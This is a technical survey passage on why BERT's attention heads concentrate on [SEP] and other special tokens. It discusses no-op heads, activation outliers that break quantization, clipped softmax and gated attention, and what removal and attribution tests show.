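Norms score higher than raw weights in both columns, but the rest of the ranking depends on the test. GlobEnc is best in one column and worse than chance in the other, and even the highest score in the second column is modest. In a third test, Ferrando and colleagues removed the words that each method ranked highest and measured how far the predicted probability fell. On SST-2 it fell by 0.317 with their own method, 0.174 with GlobEnc and 0.074 with attention weights.

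In Modarressi and colleagues' results, including the first normalization lowers the correlation from 0.73 to −0.21, and including the second as well raises it to 0.77. They found that a few entries of γ are extreme in both normalizations but in opposite directions, so the two largely offset each other. Ferrando and colleagues found that the second normalization made almost no difference to their method, perhaps because their method does not square the entries and so gives less weight to a few extreme ones. A low or high score for [SEP] could therefore depend on whether its vector is concentrated in those few coordinates.

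None of these tests was designed for [SEP]. They score a measure on how well it finds important words, and a measure can do that well and still be wrong about how little [SEP] contributes. I would trust it more to calculate directly how far BERT's output vectors move when f(x_SEP) is set to zero, and to report the result separately for each head.

### Leaving special tokens out

Many studies exclude special tokens or sinks before further analysis. Clark and colleagues did this when searching for grammatical heads, as did Vig and Belinkov in their study of GPT-2 and Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) in their main removal test on Llama.

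This is reasonable if the question is which word a head prefers, since removing [SEP] does not change the order of the other tokens. It is riskier if the question is what the head does to the model's predictions. Rogers and colleagues warn that ignoring these tokens is unsafe if they matter when the model runs. Two hypothetical heads show the problem:

| | [SEP] | Verb | Other word | Verb and other word after dropping [SEP] |
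|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Head B | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

Once we drop [SEP] and rescale the remaining weights, the two maps are identical. But if [SEP] has a transformed vector close to zero and the words have the same transformed vectors in both heads, head B adds nine times as much to the token as head A. Reporting the dropped share alongside the map would preserve this difference. If the transformed vector of [SEP] is not close to zero, dropping it also hides part of what the head adds.

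The original weights can be useful, as in Clark and colleagues' grammar probe. For each word, the probe predicts which other word governs it, using a learned combination of the weights from all the heads. A head that gives most of its attention to [SEP] puts little weight on the words, so it has little influence on the prediction. Rescaling would give that head as much influence as one that attends mainly to words. A version of the probe that also used word vectors found the right governing word 77% of the time.

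Normalized contribution scores have a similar weakness. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses Value Zeroing to trace how cue words shape a target word's vector, and scales the scores in each context to sum to 1. The scaling makes words easy to compare, but a layer where no token has much effect gets the same total as a layer where several do.

Value Zeroing, contribution norms, and Clark and colleagues' gradient test do not measure what would happen if the attention on [SEP] went to other tokens instead. Fully interpreting a head therefore requires both its attention weights and its contribution norms.

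### Attention as explanation

The [SEP] pattern is also relevant to a wider dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that they do not. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) summarizes their results as showing that attention weights are inconsistent with other measures of importance and that changing the weights does not significantly affect predictions.

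Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in the same year that a fair test must consider the whole model, not just the weights. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes their tests. In one, they replaced the learned weights with uniform ones. On tasks where the model did equally well, attention was unnecessary, so finding alternative weights was not evidence against it. In another, they gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word without context. The simpler model did better with these weights than with weights it learned itself, which suggests that they contain information about the words.

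Brunner and colleagues' proof partly supports Jain and Wallace, since it guarantees that different weights can give exactly the same output in a long input. But the weights cannot vary freely, because the head computes them from queries and keys, and changing those for one token can affect the weights for others. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore uses a stricter test, counting alternative weights only if the head's own query and key computation could produce them. This is close to Wiegreffe and Pinter's requirement that alternatives come from a model rather than an arbitrary edit.

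A large attention weight on [SEP] is poor evidence that the model drew information from [SEP], but it can still be good evidence that the head took little from the words.

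## How the network makes separators a default target

A head can use [SEP] as a default target only if [SEP] gets much higher scores than the words and its transformed vector is short. Three researchers at Qualcomm gave the most detailed account of how BERT produces the high scores. They were trying to compress the model, and found the mechanism because it involves a few numbers so large that compression fails.

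### Very large values at separators

Quantization compresses a network by storing its numbers with fewer bits. With 8 bits, each number must be rounded to one of 256 evenly spaced levels between the smallest and largest values. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) tried 8-bit quantization on BERT-base models fine-tuned for GLUE tasks. Rounding the learned parameters did no harm. Also rounding the activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, lowered the average score from 83.1 to 71.0.

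They then exempted one kind of activation at a time from rounding. Rounding all activations cut accuracy on MNLI from 84.9% to 42.7%. Most of the loss came from rounding the sums that each layer forms when it adds the feed-forward network's output to its residual connection. Exempting these sums brought accuracy back to 82.6%, and exempting them only in layers 10 and 11 brought it back to 81.2%.

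The sums contain outliers, which Bondarenko and colleagues define as values more than six standard deviations from the mean. The outliers occur in the same few of the 768 dimensions across texts and tend to occur at [SEP]. BERT-large, RoBERTa and MobileBERT have similarly extreme values.

In 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues counted the outliers in the feed-forward output of layers 10 and 11 of a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI. More than 97% were at [SEP], periods or commas. All of them were in seven dimensions, mostly 180 and 720. Because the 97% is a share of outliers, it doesn't show how many periods and commas have one.

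### From an outlier to an attention weight

Layer normalization comes between the feed-forward network and the next layer's heads and limits how large an outlier can be when it reaches them. The table shows a vector with one outlier and 767 other numbers that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table leaves out the learned γ and β.

| Outlier before normalization | Outlier after normalization | Standard deviation of the other numbers afterwards |
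|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 16.2 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 24.2 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 26.7 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 27.4 | 0.14 |

After layer normalization, a single number can never exceed √767, or about 27.7. Raising the outlier from 50 to 200 therefore adds only about 3 to what the next layer receives. Bondarenko and colleagues say this is why the feed-forward network has to write such large values.

The next layer computes each key as xW_K + b_K. If one of the 768 entries of x is far larger than the rest, the key is roughly that entry times the corresponding row of W_K. Suppose the normalized outlier is 24 and a query's dot product with that row is 3. The outlier then adds 24 × 3 / 8 = 9 to the separator's score. If the other 127 tokens have scores of zero, the separator gets 98% of the attention. Queries from very different tokens can all give the separator a high score this way because they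 share the query bias b_Q.

Bondarenko and colleagues looked for this pattern in head 6 of layer 11, where most tokens attend to [SEP]. They multiplied queries and keys entry by entry, without summing the 64 products. The same few products were large whenever the key belonged to [SEP], and these determined where the attention went. The evidence is a figure showing only one text, but it connects the outliers directly to attention.

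It is less clear how the separators' value vectors become small. Bondarenko and colleagues say only that the network can learn this. The outlier may help here too, because as it grows, normalization shrinks the other numbers and the vectors at different separators become more alike. W_V and b_V then have to cancel almost the same vector every time, which should be easier to learn. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation in BERT.

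### Full and partial no-ops in head 3

Bondarenko and colleagues illustrated the resulting behavior with head 3, which they associate with dimension 180. They plotted its attention weights, value vectors and their product for several MNLI texts. In some texts, nearly all the attention goes to [SEP], periods and commas, whose values are small, so the head adds almost nothing to any token. In others, the separators still get a large share, but some tokens attend to words, and the head updates only those tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues call this a selective update, which the no-op reading predicts for a head whose function applies to only some tokens.

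The association between dimension 180 and head 3 is doubtful, however. Bondarenko and colleagues assign each head a block of 64 consecutive dimensions, which gives head 3 dimensions 128 to 191. This division applies to the heads' concatenated outputs before the output matrix mixes them. It does not apply to their inputs, because every head computes its queries, keys and values from all 768 dimensions. An outlier in dimension 180 can therefore affect the attention scores in all 12 heads. The maps are still good examples of no-ops, but they don't show that head 3 is specially linked to this outlier.

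### Why the outliers keep growing

A softmax weight is never exactly zero, so a head that attends to [SEP] always gives the words some weight too. If that weight raises the loss, training can lower the loss by raising the score of [SEP] further. In a 128-token input, [SEP] gets 99% of the attention when its score is 9.4 above the others, 99.9% when it is 11.8 above, and 99.99% when it is 14.1 above. Bondarenko and colleagues argue that training therefore keeps increasing the outliers for as long as it continues.

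The push also weakens as a word's attention weight approaches zero, because the gradient for the word's score is proportional to that weight. Cutting the remaining weight tenfold requires widening the gap between scores by only 2.3. The argument explains why growth doesn't stop, but not why values would reach the hundreds.

A head can also get a large lead without large activations. A lead of 9.4 requires a difference of about 75 between dot products, which 64 entries could supply with an average of 1.2 each. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* constructs two kinds of head that make selected tokens attend to a sink. One uses very large entries in the sink's vector, while the other uses ordinary vectors and query and key matrices that strongly amplify one direction. BERT could in principle have had larger query and key weights, or a larger γ in layer normalization, instead of larger feed-forward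 outputs.

The size of activation outliers can depend heavily on training settings. Bondarenko and colleagues trained a version of OPT-125M, a small left-to-right model from Meta, with weight decay on γ, a penalty that keeps these parameters small. The largest activation fell from 340 to 88, while the model predicted text about as well as before. It still used ordinary softmax attention, so outlier size can't be a simple measure of how much a model needs no-ops.

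### Removing outlier dimensions

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that BERT stops working well without its outliers, which suggests that outliers do more than help heads to do nothing. They looked for dimensions in which both the γ and the β of a layer's final normalization lie at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has two, 308 and 381. Setting γ and β to zero in these dimensions in all 12 layers changes 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters.

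This raised the masked-word loss from 2.30 to 4.53, while removing two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31 on average. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose from about 10 to 93. Removing the dimensions from fine-tuned models lowered scores by 9 to 44 points, depending on the task. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed them before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 3 points. A model can evidently learn a substitute for whatever these dimensions do during fine-tuning.

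In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues repeated the removal and looked at the attention maps. In the one example they show, the vertical stripes in layer 10 disappear. They suggest that BERT fails because its heads can no longer focus on the special tokens. This would fit the no-op reading, since a head without a default target has to add a mixture of words to every token.

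This test can't isolate the effect of attention to separators, because the removal changes much more than that. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in dimensions 308 and 381 at up to 95% of all tokens. Removing these dimensions alters nearly every vector in the network, so the failure could come from any part of it. Both dimensions are among the seven that Bondarenko and colleagues list, but most of the outliers at separators are in dimensions 180 and 720. Kovaleva and colleagues also removed each of the other dimensions in turn, which raised the loss by only 0.01 on average, but that average doesn't show the effect of removing 180 or 720.

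### Word frequency as a rival cause

Puccetti and colleagues propose that outliers come from the very uneven frequencies of tokens in text. To test this, they trained three copies of BERT-medium, a smaller version of BERT, from the same starting point on differently prepared text. They then fine-tuned each on MNLI and removed its outlier dimensions one at a time.

| Training text | MNLI accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging dimension |
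|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| One [SEP] per 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| [SEP] after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Evening out the frequencies made the outliers much less important. It also corrupted the text, as Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge, so the weaker model may simply have had less performance to lose. The second row complicates their explanation, because the model depended more heavily on its outlier dimension even though [SEP] was about ten times rarer in this text. They suggest that a model with only one effective outlier relies on it more.

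Word frequency could influence which tokens acquire outliers, while the need for a default target for no-op attention could give training a reason to enlarge them. Evidence from images suggests that word frequency can't be the whole cause. Bondarenko and colleagues found outliers in a vision transformer, mostly at uninformative patches such as the background. A head in the next layer gave most of its attention to the same patches, and their value vectors were smaller than those of other patches.

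### Two ways to let a head do nothing

Bondarenko and colleagues hypothesized that outliers grow because attention heads need them in order to output nothing. To test this, they trained BERT-base from scratch with a modified attention mechanism that lets heads output nothing by other means. If the hypothesis is right, outliers should stay small in this model.

The first change is clipped softmax. It stretches the softmax weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1, then cuts off whatever lies outside:

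α′ = clip((ζ + c)α − c, 0, 1)

Here clip replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. The constants ζ ≥ 1 and c ≥ 0 are fixed before training, and ζ = 1 with c = 0 gives ordinary softmax. The best setting for BERT was ζ = 1 and c = 0.025, so α′ = 1.025α − 0.025 whenever this is positive. A weight of 0.9 barely changes, a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.078, and any weight below about 0.024 becomes exactly 0. A clipped weight passes no gradient back, so it no longer pushes the attention scores further apart during training.

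The clipped weights no longer have to sum to 1. In a 128-token input, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of about 0.008, which is below the cutoff. Clipping sets all of these weights to zero, so the head outputs zero without needing a default target.

The second change is gated attention, which keeps ordinary softmax and multiplies the result by a gate:

output for token i = π_i Σ_j α_ij v(x_j), where π_i = sigmoid(G(x_i))

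The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. G is a very small network, learned separately for each head, that takes 64 of the token's 768 numbers as input. A gate close to 0 switches the head off for token i, wherever its attention goes. The gate explicitly controls the size of the head's output, which attention to an empty token does implicitly.

### Results for BERT

Bondarenko and colleagues trained each version twice and report averages.

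| | Standard softmax | Clipped softmax | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 735 | 21.5 | 39.2 |
| Perplexity | 4.49 | 4.39 | 4.45 |
| Perplexity after 8-bit quantization | 1294 | 4.52 | 4.65 |

The largest activation is the greatest absolute value in the output of an attention layer, averaged over the validation texts. In the paper's diagrams, an attention layer includes the feed-forward network. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts masked words, and lower is better. A perplexity of 4.49 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 4.49 equally likely tokens. Both changes nearly eliminated the outliers without making prediction worse.

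The last row shows the practical benefit. If the activations run from −5 to 735, neighboring 8-bit levels are 2.9 apart, and every value between about −1.4 and 1.4 rounds to the same number. If they run from −5 to 21.5, the levels are 0.1 apart. The figure of 1294 is very unstable, with a standard deviation of 1046, and it depends on how the range is chosen. With another method, standard BERT reached 6.49 even with its parameters stored in 6 bits. The difference from the modified models remains, but 1294 mostly reflects one crude form of rounding.

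*Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?* (Liao and Monz, 2024) repeated the clipped-softmax experiment in three sizes of BERT. Clipped softmax reduced the largest activation from 802 to 49 in BERT-small, from 3857 to 79 in BERT-base and from 151 to 41 in BERT-large, so the effect is not limited to one laboratory's training runs. Surprisingly, standard BERT-large had much smaller outliers than standard BERT-base, and quantization raised its perplexity only from 4.84 to 5.54.

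Liao and Monz also found that the clipped BERT-base did worse after fine-tuning on GLUE, averaging 68.1 against 81.7 for the standard one. They attribute the drop to input length. Bondarenko and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, where c = 0.025 clips evenly spread attention weights to zero. In a 25-token input, each even share is 0.04, which is above the cutoff, and the clipped weights sum to 0.4, so a head that learned to switch off by spreading its attention would no longer be off. Adjusting c to the input length raised the average only to 73.8, so length explains at most part of the loss.

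### Does the need for a no-op cause the outliers?

The retraining results show that BERT can predict masked words equally well without large outliers. They also support a causal link between no-ops and outliers, because two different ways of letting a head output nothing both shrank the outliers. A control experiment adds to the evidence. Bondarenko and colleagues clipped only at the upper end, so that attention weights could be exactly 1 but not exactly 0, and the largest activation stayed at 741.

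The results are less favorable to the claim that outliers grow because softmax can't reach exact zero. A sigmoid gate can't reach zero either, yet gating worked. The amount of clipping matters too:

| c | Cutoff as a multiple of an even share | Largest activation | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 735 | 4.49 | 1294 |
| 0.003 | 0.4 | 688 | 4.46 | 636 |
| 0.005 | 0.6 | 407 | 4.44 | 75 |
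| 0.01 | 1.3 | 198 | 4.35 | 7.06 |
| 0.015 | 1.9 | 39 | 4.37 | 4.54 |
| 0.025 | 3.1 | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| 0.04 | 4.9 | 20 | 4.51 | 4.65 |

With c = 0.003, a head can give every word a weight of exactly zero. If the words share the rest of the attention equally, [SEP] needs only 62% of the total attention, which takes a lead of about 5. Yet the outliers stayed almost as large as before, when they should have shrunk if softmax's inability to reach zero were the main cause. They became small only when the cutoff was well above an even share, where a head can switch off without favoring any token. This suggests that the need for a default target matters more than the small weights softmax leaves on the words. The comparison is far from conclusive, because it rests on two training runs per setting and a head's other weights are rarely equal.

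Besides permitting no-ops, clipping at c = 0.025 prevents a head from giving positive weight to more than 40 tokens, so the head can no longer average over a whole 128-token text. Clipping also blocks many gradients. Either effect could change how the network develops, although gating shrinks the outliers without either side effect.

Bondarenko and colleagues did not report how much attention the retrained models give to separators, so we can't tell whether [SEP] lost its role as a default target or kept it without the outliers. Their example attention maps still show full and partial no-ops, with small weights more spread out under clipping. The experiment also doesn't explain why BERT favors separators over other tokens. The retrained models learned only masked-word prediction, whereas the original BERT also learned next-sentence prediction.

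*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* later trained vision transformers with and without gates and counted their sinks. As the hypothesis predicts, the gated model had no detectable no-op sinks, compared with 0.25 per image in the standard one. But gating also increased the number of sinks that add a substantial shared vector to many tokens, from 0.09 to 3.80 per image.

### The failure on OPT

Clipped softmax did not help OPT-125M, and in 2023 Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. They mainly compare a standard model trained without weight decay on γ to modified models trained with it. The table also includes their appendix result for the standard model trained with the same weight decay.

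| Version of OPT-125M | Largest activation | Perplexity | 8-bit perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 340 | 15.84 | 21.2 |
| Standard, weight decay on γ | 88 | 15.96 | 39.5 |
| Clipped, weight decay on γ | 63 | 16.29 | 37.2 |
| Gated, weight decay on γ | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.0 |

Compared with the matching baseline, clipping changed the largest activation and the 8-bit perplexity by no more than the variation between runs. It did not make quantization worse, although the main comparison suggests that it did, but it made ordinary prediction slightly worse. Gating worked well on every measure and also reduced the outliers in versions with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

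Liao and Monz attribute the failure to OPT's left-to-right attention. In BERT, every token attends to the whole input, so one value of c works for all of them. In OPT, the tenth token can attend to only ten tokens, while the last can attend to 512. With the c that Bondarenko and colleagues selected, evenly spread attention becomes zero only from the 44th token on. Liao and Monz therefore let c depend on the token's position. Perplexity returned to 15.86 and 8-bit perplexity fell to 18.3, but the largest activation was still 241.

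Their choice of c may be why the outliers remained. It makes the stretched weights always sum to 0.9 before clipping. A head that spreads its attention evenly then produces 90% of its normal output, so it still needs a default target in order to switch off. In the larger OPT-350M, their version did worse after quantization than the standard model. These results show that making exact zeros available is not enough, but they don't contradict the no-op hypothesis, since gating succeeded in the same models.

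The vision transformer results need a similar correction. In the main comparison, clipping and gating each cut the largest activation from 359 to below 80. But the modified models also had an extra layer normalization near the input, which alone brought the standard model down to 81. Without it, clipping reached 69 and gating 86, so both changes work, but their effects don't add to that of normalization.

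### What the proofs of 2026 cover

Two theoretical results from 2026 address parts of this mechanism. In one, Ran-Milo proves that softmax forces a sink at the opening token in a task where the model must output an average at a trigger token and zero everywhere else.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that content tokens keep a noticeable weight at some position where the output should be zero. The model can be accurate there only if it shrinks the value vectors of those tokens to almost nothing.
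2. The content varies continuously, so these tokens include two that clearly differ in some coordinate.
3. Place each of the two before the same trigger. The correct averages differ, but the model has erased both tokens and gives nearly the same output, so at least one answer is wrong.

Ran-Milo notes that the argument works for any attention whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount, provided that an extra token never raises another token's weight. It does not apply to ReLU attention, whose weights can all be zero at once. It also does not apply to clipped softmax or gated attention, because clipping can bring the sum of the weights to zero and a gate can bring it arbitrarily close. The theorem therefore supports the idea behind both changes, and it fits Liao and Monz's result for OPT, where an even spread of attention still had to produce most of the normal output.

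The theorem does not apply directly to BERT, where every token can affect every other. It assumes that no token attends to later ones, and the proof uses this to reduce long inputs to short ones. The one-layer version also leaves out the residual connection and the feed-forward network, and it assumes that the input has exactly one token without content. BERT's input has [CLS] and at least one [SEP], so a bidirectional version would presumably force attention onto these tokens as a group without singling out [SEP]. When Ran-Milo trained deeper models with residual connections, sinks appeared in some heads but not in all.

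The lemma in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* needs fewer assumptions and does apply to BERT. Under this lemma, a head that puts all its attention on one token can output zero only if that token's transformed vector is zero. The proof requires only that the output be a weighted average, so the lemma holds whether attention runs in one direction or both. Softmax never puts all the attention on one token, so BERT can approach this case but not reach it.

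The lemma covers a single sink, but BERT's two-text inputs have two [SEP] tokens. If a head gives each of them half its attention, its output is the average of their transformed vectors. The head is then a no-op whenever the two vectors are equal in length and opposite in direction, even if both are long.

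## Whether separators carry information, and what removal tests show

Clark and colleagues argued against the idea that [SEP] holds a summary of its text segment for other tokens to read. A year later, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) defended a similar idea in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, concluding that BERT stores general context at [SEP] and that a head with a vertical stripe on [SEP] collects this context for the attending tokens.

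### Tracing a head's output to the input words

Because vectors mix information from several tokens after the first layer, an attention map from a later layer doesn't show which input words a head's output depends on. Pascual and colleagues traced this with Hidden Token Attribution, a method from Brunner and colleagues' earlier work. It measures how much a head's output for token i would change if the starting vector of an input word w changed slightly. If o_i is the head's output before the output matrix, and e_w is the vector of w before the first layer, the contribution of w is

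C(w, i) = ||∂o_i/∂e_w|| / Σ_u ||∂o_i/∂e_u||

The derivative is a table with one number for each pair of an output entry and an input entry, and the double bars give its overall size. The sum in the denominator runs over all input tokens, so the contributions add up to 1, as attention weights do.

Pascual and colleagues applied this to BERT-base, without fine-tuning, on 1,800 sentence pairs from MNLI. They kept every input to 64 tokens or fewer, because in longer inputs different attention weights can give the same output. After four layers, the correlation between a head's attention weights and the contributions of the input words was below 0.5 in most heads. In the last four layers, the median correlation across heads was below 0.25, so attention maps from late layers are a poor guide to which input words contribute to a head's output.

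The claim about [SEP] comes from individual maps, and Pascual and colleagues did not measure how much context passes through [SEP] across their 1,800 pairs. In their examples, a head whose attention map has stripes on [SEP] and [CLS] has no stripes in its contribution map. Many words contribute, and those near the attending token tend to contribute most. Heads whose tokens attend within their own segment keep their block pattern, but only up to layer 4.

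### Does this conflict with [SEP] attending to itself?

Although [SEP] attends almost only to [SEP] tokens, the residual connection could preserve context that the token took in during the first few layers. Consistent with this, the block heads collect information mainly from within a segment up to layer 4, and heavy attention to [SEP] starts in layer 5.

Kobayashi and colleagues' 2021 measurements suggest that the information could last. In each layer's attention block, on average about 81% of a token's new vector comes from the token itself. If these shares multiplied across layers, about 29% of a vector from layer 4 would remain after six more layers. This estimate is rough because it omits the feed-forward networks and uses an average over all tokens rather than a figure for [SEP], but the two findings are still compatible.

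Whether the heads that attend to [SEP] pass that context on is harder to tell from Hidden Token Attribution. The head's output is o_i = Σ_k α_ik v_k, where v_k is the value vector of token k, so its derivative has two parts:

∂o_i/∂e_w = Σ_k α_ik ∂v_k/∂e_w + Σ_k v_k ∂α_ik/∂e_w

Information that travels from w through [SEP] appears only in the [SEP] term of the first sum. The other terms cover the small weights the head gives to ordinary tokens. The second sum covers changes in the attention weights. For example, in a head where objects attend to their verbs, replacing the verb may move attention to [SEP]. This shift changes the output even if the value vector of [SEP] is the same in every text.

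The method also does not account for the length of a value vector. With the attention weights held fixed, the derivative of α v(x) with respect to x is α times the matrix W_V, whatever the length of v(x). A head that gives [SEP] 90% of its attention and takes a zero vector from it would therefore still get a high score for [SEP]. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* raises a related objection, that a gradient measures sensitivity but not the impact of the input vector. Leaving out vector length probably also explains why the method passed its validation so easily. Within a single layer, its scores correlated with the attention weights above 0.85 in 90% of heads, as they would if each score were little more than the weight times a constant.

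The contributions always add up to 1, so a near no-op could look like a head that collects general context. Pascual and colleagues' maps are good evidence that the vectors at [SEP] depend on the text, but weaker evidence that tokens attending to [SEP] receive much of that information.

### What the vectors at separators contain

The vector that enters layer 1 at [SEP] does not yet contain information from other tokens, so the only information it carries about the text is the position of [SEP]. The position of the last [SEP] gives the length of the text.

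Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, found that the separators keep this information while other tokens lose it. For each layer of BERT-base, they averaged the vectors of all tokens except [CLS] and padding, and trained a small model to predict the sentence's word count from the average. The rounded prediction was right for 91% of sentences at the first layer and 44% at the last. To find out which tokens the prediction relied on, they multiplied each token's vector by the gradient of the prediction with respect to the average.

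In the higher layers, [SEP] and the full stop contributed most. Plots of the vectors are consistent with this, since in the last layers those of [SEP] and the full stop still form distinct patterns by position, while those of "the" and "and" do not.

The vectors at separators therefore differ between texts even late in the network. But length is very limited information, far from a summary of the text. For predicting the tense of the main verb and the grammatical number of its object, the tokens that contributed most included articles and word endings such as "-ed" and "-s". [SEP] could still hold a copy of this information, since a trained predictor need not use every copy.

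Such a predictor also takes the whole vector x as input, including any directions that W_V discards, so the information it uses at [SEP] may never reach other tokens.

### Why [CLS] is a separate case

[CLS] has the same token, position and segment embeddings in every input, so it always enters the first layer as the same vector. A layer-1 head that attends to [CLS] adds a learned constant vector, scaled by the attention weight, and gets no information about the text from [CLS].

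In the last layer, [CLS] attends broadly (an entropy of 3.89 nats), and the vector it passes to the next-sentence classifier clearly contains information about the text. No other token attends to that vector, because no layer follows. Other tokens attend to [CLS] most heavily in the early layers, when it has had little chance to collect information from them.

The classifier's success is therefore not evidence against reading early attention to [CLS] as a no-op. The classifier also doesn't make [CLS] an especially good summary before fine-tuning. In Mohebbi and colleagues' 2021 tests, the average of the other tokens' vectors did as well as [CLS] or better in most layers.

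### Three claims inside "no-op"

Researchers who describe attention to [SEP] as a no-op may mean that the vector it adds is short, that this vector is the same for every text, or that it carries no information about the text. Some of these claims can be true of a head while others are false. The table shows what one token receives from [SEP] through each of four hypothetical heads in two texts, A and B.

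| Head | f(x) of [SEP] in A and B | Weight in A and B | Vector added in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.9 and 0.3 | (0, 0) and (0, 0) |
| Q | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 0.9 and 0.9 | (2.7, 0) and (2.7, 0) |
| R | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 0.9 and 0.3 | (2.7, 0) and (0.9, 0) |
| S | (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) | 0.9 and 0.9 | (0.09, 0) and (0, 0.09) |

Head P is a no-op in every sense. Head Q adds a large, fixed offset that carries no information about the text. Head R's transformed vector is also fixed, but its attention weight differs between A and B, so the attending token still receives information about the text. Head S adds a vector close to zero that nonetheless distinguishes the texts perfectly.

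The contribution norm tests for shortness. It separates P and S from Q and R and shows nothing more. To test whether the vector is fixed, one can collect f(x_SEP) from a single head over many texts and calculate the mean vector c. The average squared length then splits exactly into a fixed part and a varying part:

mean of ||f||² = ||c||² + mean of ||f − c||²

The varying part is 0% of the total for Q and R and 50% for S.

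A classifier trained on the vectors added by attention to separators would show whether they reveal some property of the text. To find out whether BERT uses that information, one can then replace the value vector of [SEP] with the one from a different text, keep all the attention weights the same, and check whether the predictions get worse. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* made this swap in vision transformers, and it changed little.

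A small norm does limit what [SEP] can convey, because two short vectors cannot be far apart:

||f_A − f_B|| ≤ ||f_A|| + ||f_B||

But later layers may respond strongly to a small difference in the right direction. Kobayashi and colleagues' norms therefore support the claim that [SEP] adds little to a head's output, but they don't show whether this small contribution depends on the text.

### Replacing a head's attention

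Kovaleva and colleagues tested how fine-tuned BERT performs when a head gives every token the same attention weight, 1/L for an input of L tokens. Some heads were useful, but on every task, replacing certain others improved the result. The largest gain from replacing a single head ranged from 0.1% on STS-B to 1.2% on MRPC. Replacing all 12 heads in the first layer raised the result on RTE by 3.2%, while replacing a whole layer on QNLI or MNLI lowered the result by up to 0.2%.

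The gains deserve some caution. The 3.2% gain on RTE is the best result from trying each of 12 layers, and it amounts to about nine more correct answers on 277 validation examples.

Replacing a head's attention with uniform weights removes its default along with its learned pattern, so the test doesn't isolate attention to [SEP]. For example, a head might give the two [SEP] tokens 90% of its attention in a 128-token input and receive almost nothing from them. Uniform weights raise the share of the other 126 tokens from 10% to 98%. The head then adds the average of their contributions to every token, including those it previously barely changed.

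Uniform attention can itself come close to a no-op, because an average over many tokens can be small. If the 126 transformed vectors have length 3 and point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of only about 3/√126, or 0.27. If the vectors share a direction, the average is longer, but every token receives the same one. So although the no-op reading might lead us to expect more damage from uniform attention than Kovaleva and colleagues found, small effects are compatible with both that reading and its rivals.

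A head may not have been idle even if replacing it did no harm. Kovaleva and colleagues found two heads that tracked semantic links, but disabling either one didn't lower accuracy on any of the tasks.

Pruning a head sets its whole output to zero, so every token gets what a no-op would give it and only the head's active function is lost. Michel and colleagues (2019), cited by Kovaleva and colleagues, cut some transformer layers down to a single head without significant loss in performance. Many heads are therefore dispensable, but pruning can't show what attention to [SEP] was for, because a pruned head behaves as if it always attended to a token that contributes nothing.

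In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) averaged each head's attention maps over many texts and used the average map for every input. This replacement keeps the head's default pattern. In RoBERTa-base, about 40% of the average maps put most of their weight on the special tokens, and about 90% showed a diagonal pattern, with attention to the token itself or its neighbors. Hassid and colleagues froze the model and trained a new classifier on top for each task. The table shows scores for RoBERTa-base with all heads replaced, where 1 is a perfect score.

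| Attention in every head | CoLA (grammaticality) | SST-2 (film reviews) | MNLI | Finding names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Average map | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| All weights zero | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Replacing the heads' attention maps with fixed averages lowered scores by only 8% across six models and six tasks. In almost all cases, replacing just the half of the heads that depended least on the input caused no major loss. Much of what the heads contribute evidently doesn't require an attention pattern that changes with the text. However, a head with a fixed map can't switch between its function and its no-op default from one text to the next, which may partly explain why the CoLA score fell by a third.

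The comparison with zero weights doesn't isolate the effect of the special tokens, because the average maps also keep attention to neighboring words. That attention probably accounts for most of the difference in finding names. Deleting only the special-token columns from the average maps, once with the remaining weights rescaled and once without, would show how much attention to the special tokens contributes.

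### Removing or blocking the special tokens

In *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large to rank passages by whether they answer a search query. [CLS] and [SEP] received the most attention, and removing them lowered the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct passage) by 15%. Common function words received as much attention as other words, but removing them had no effect. Qiao and colleagues infer that BERT uses the special tokens to tell the query from the passage.

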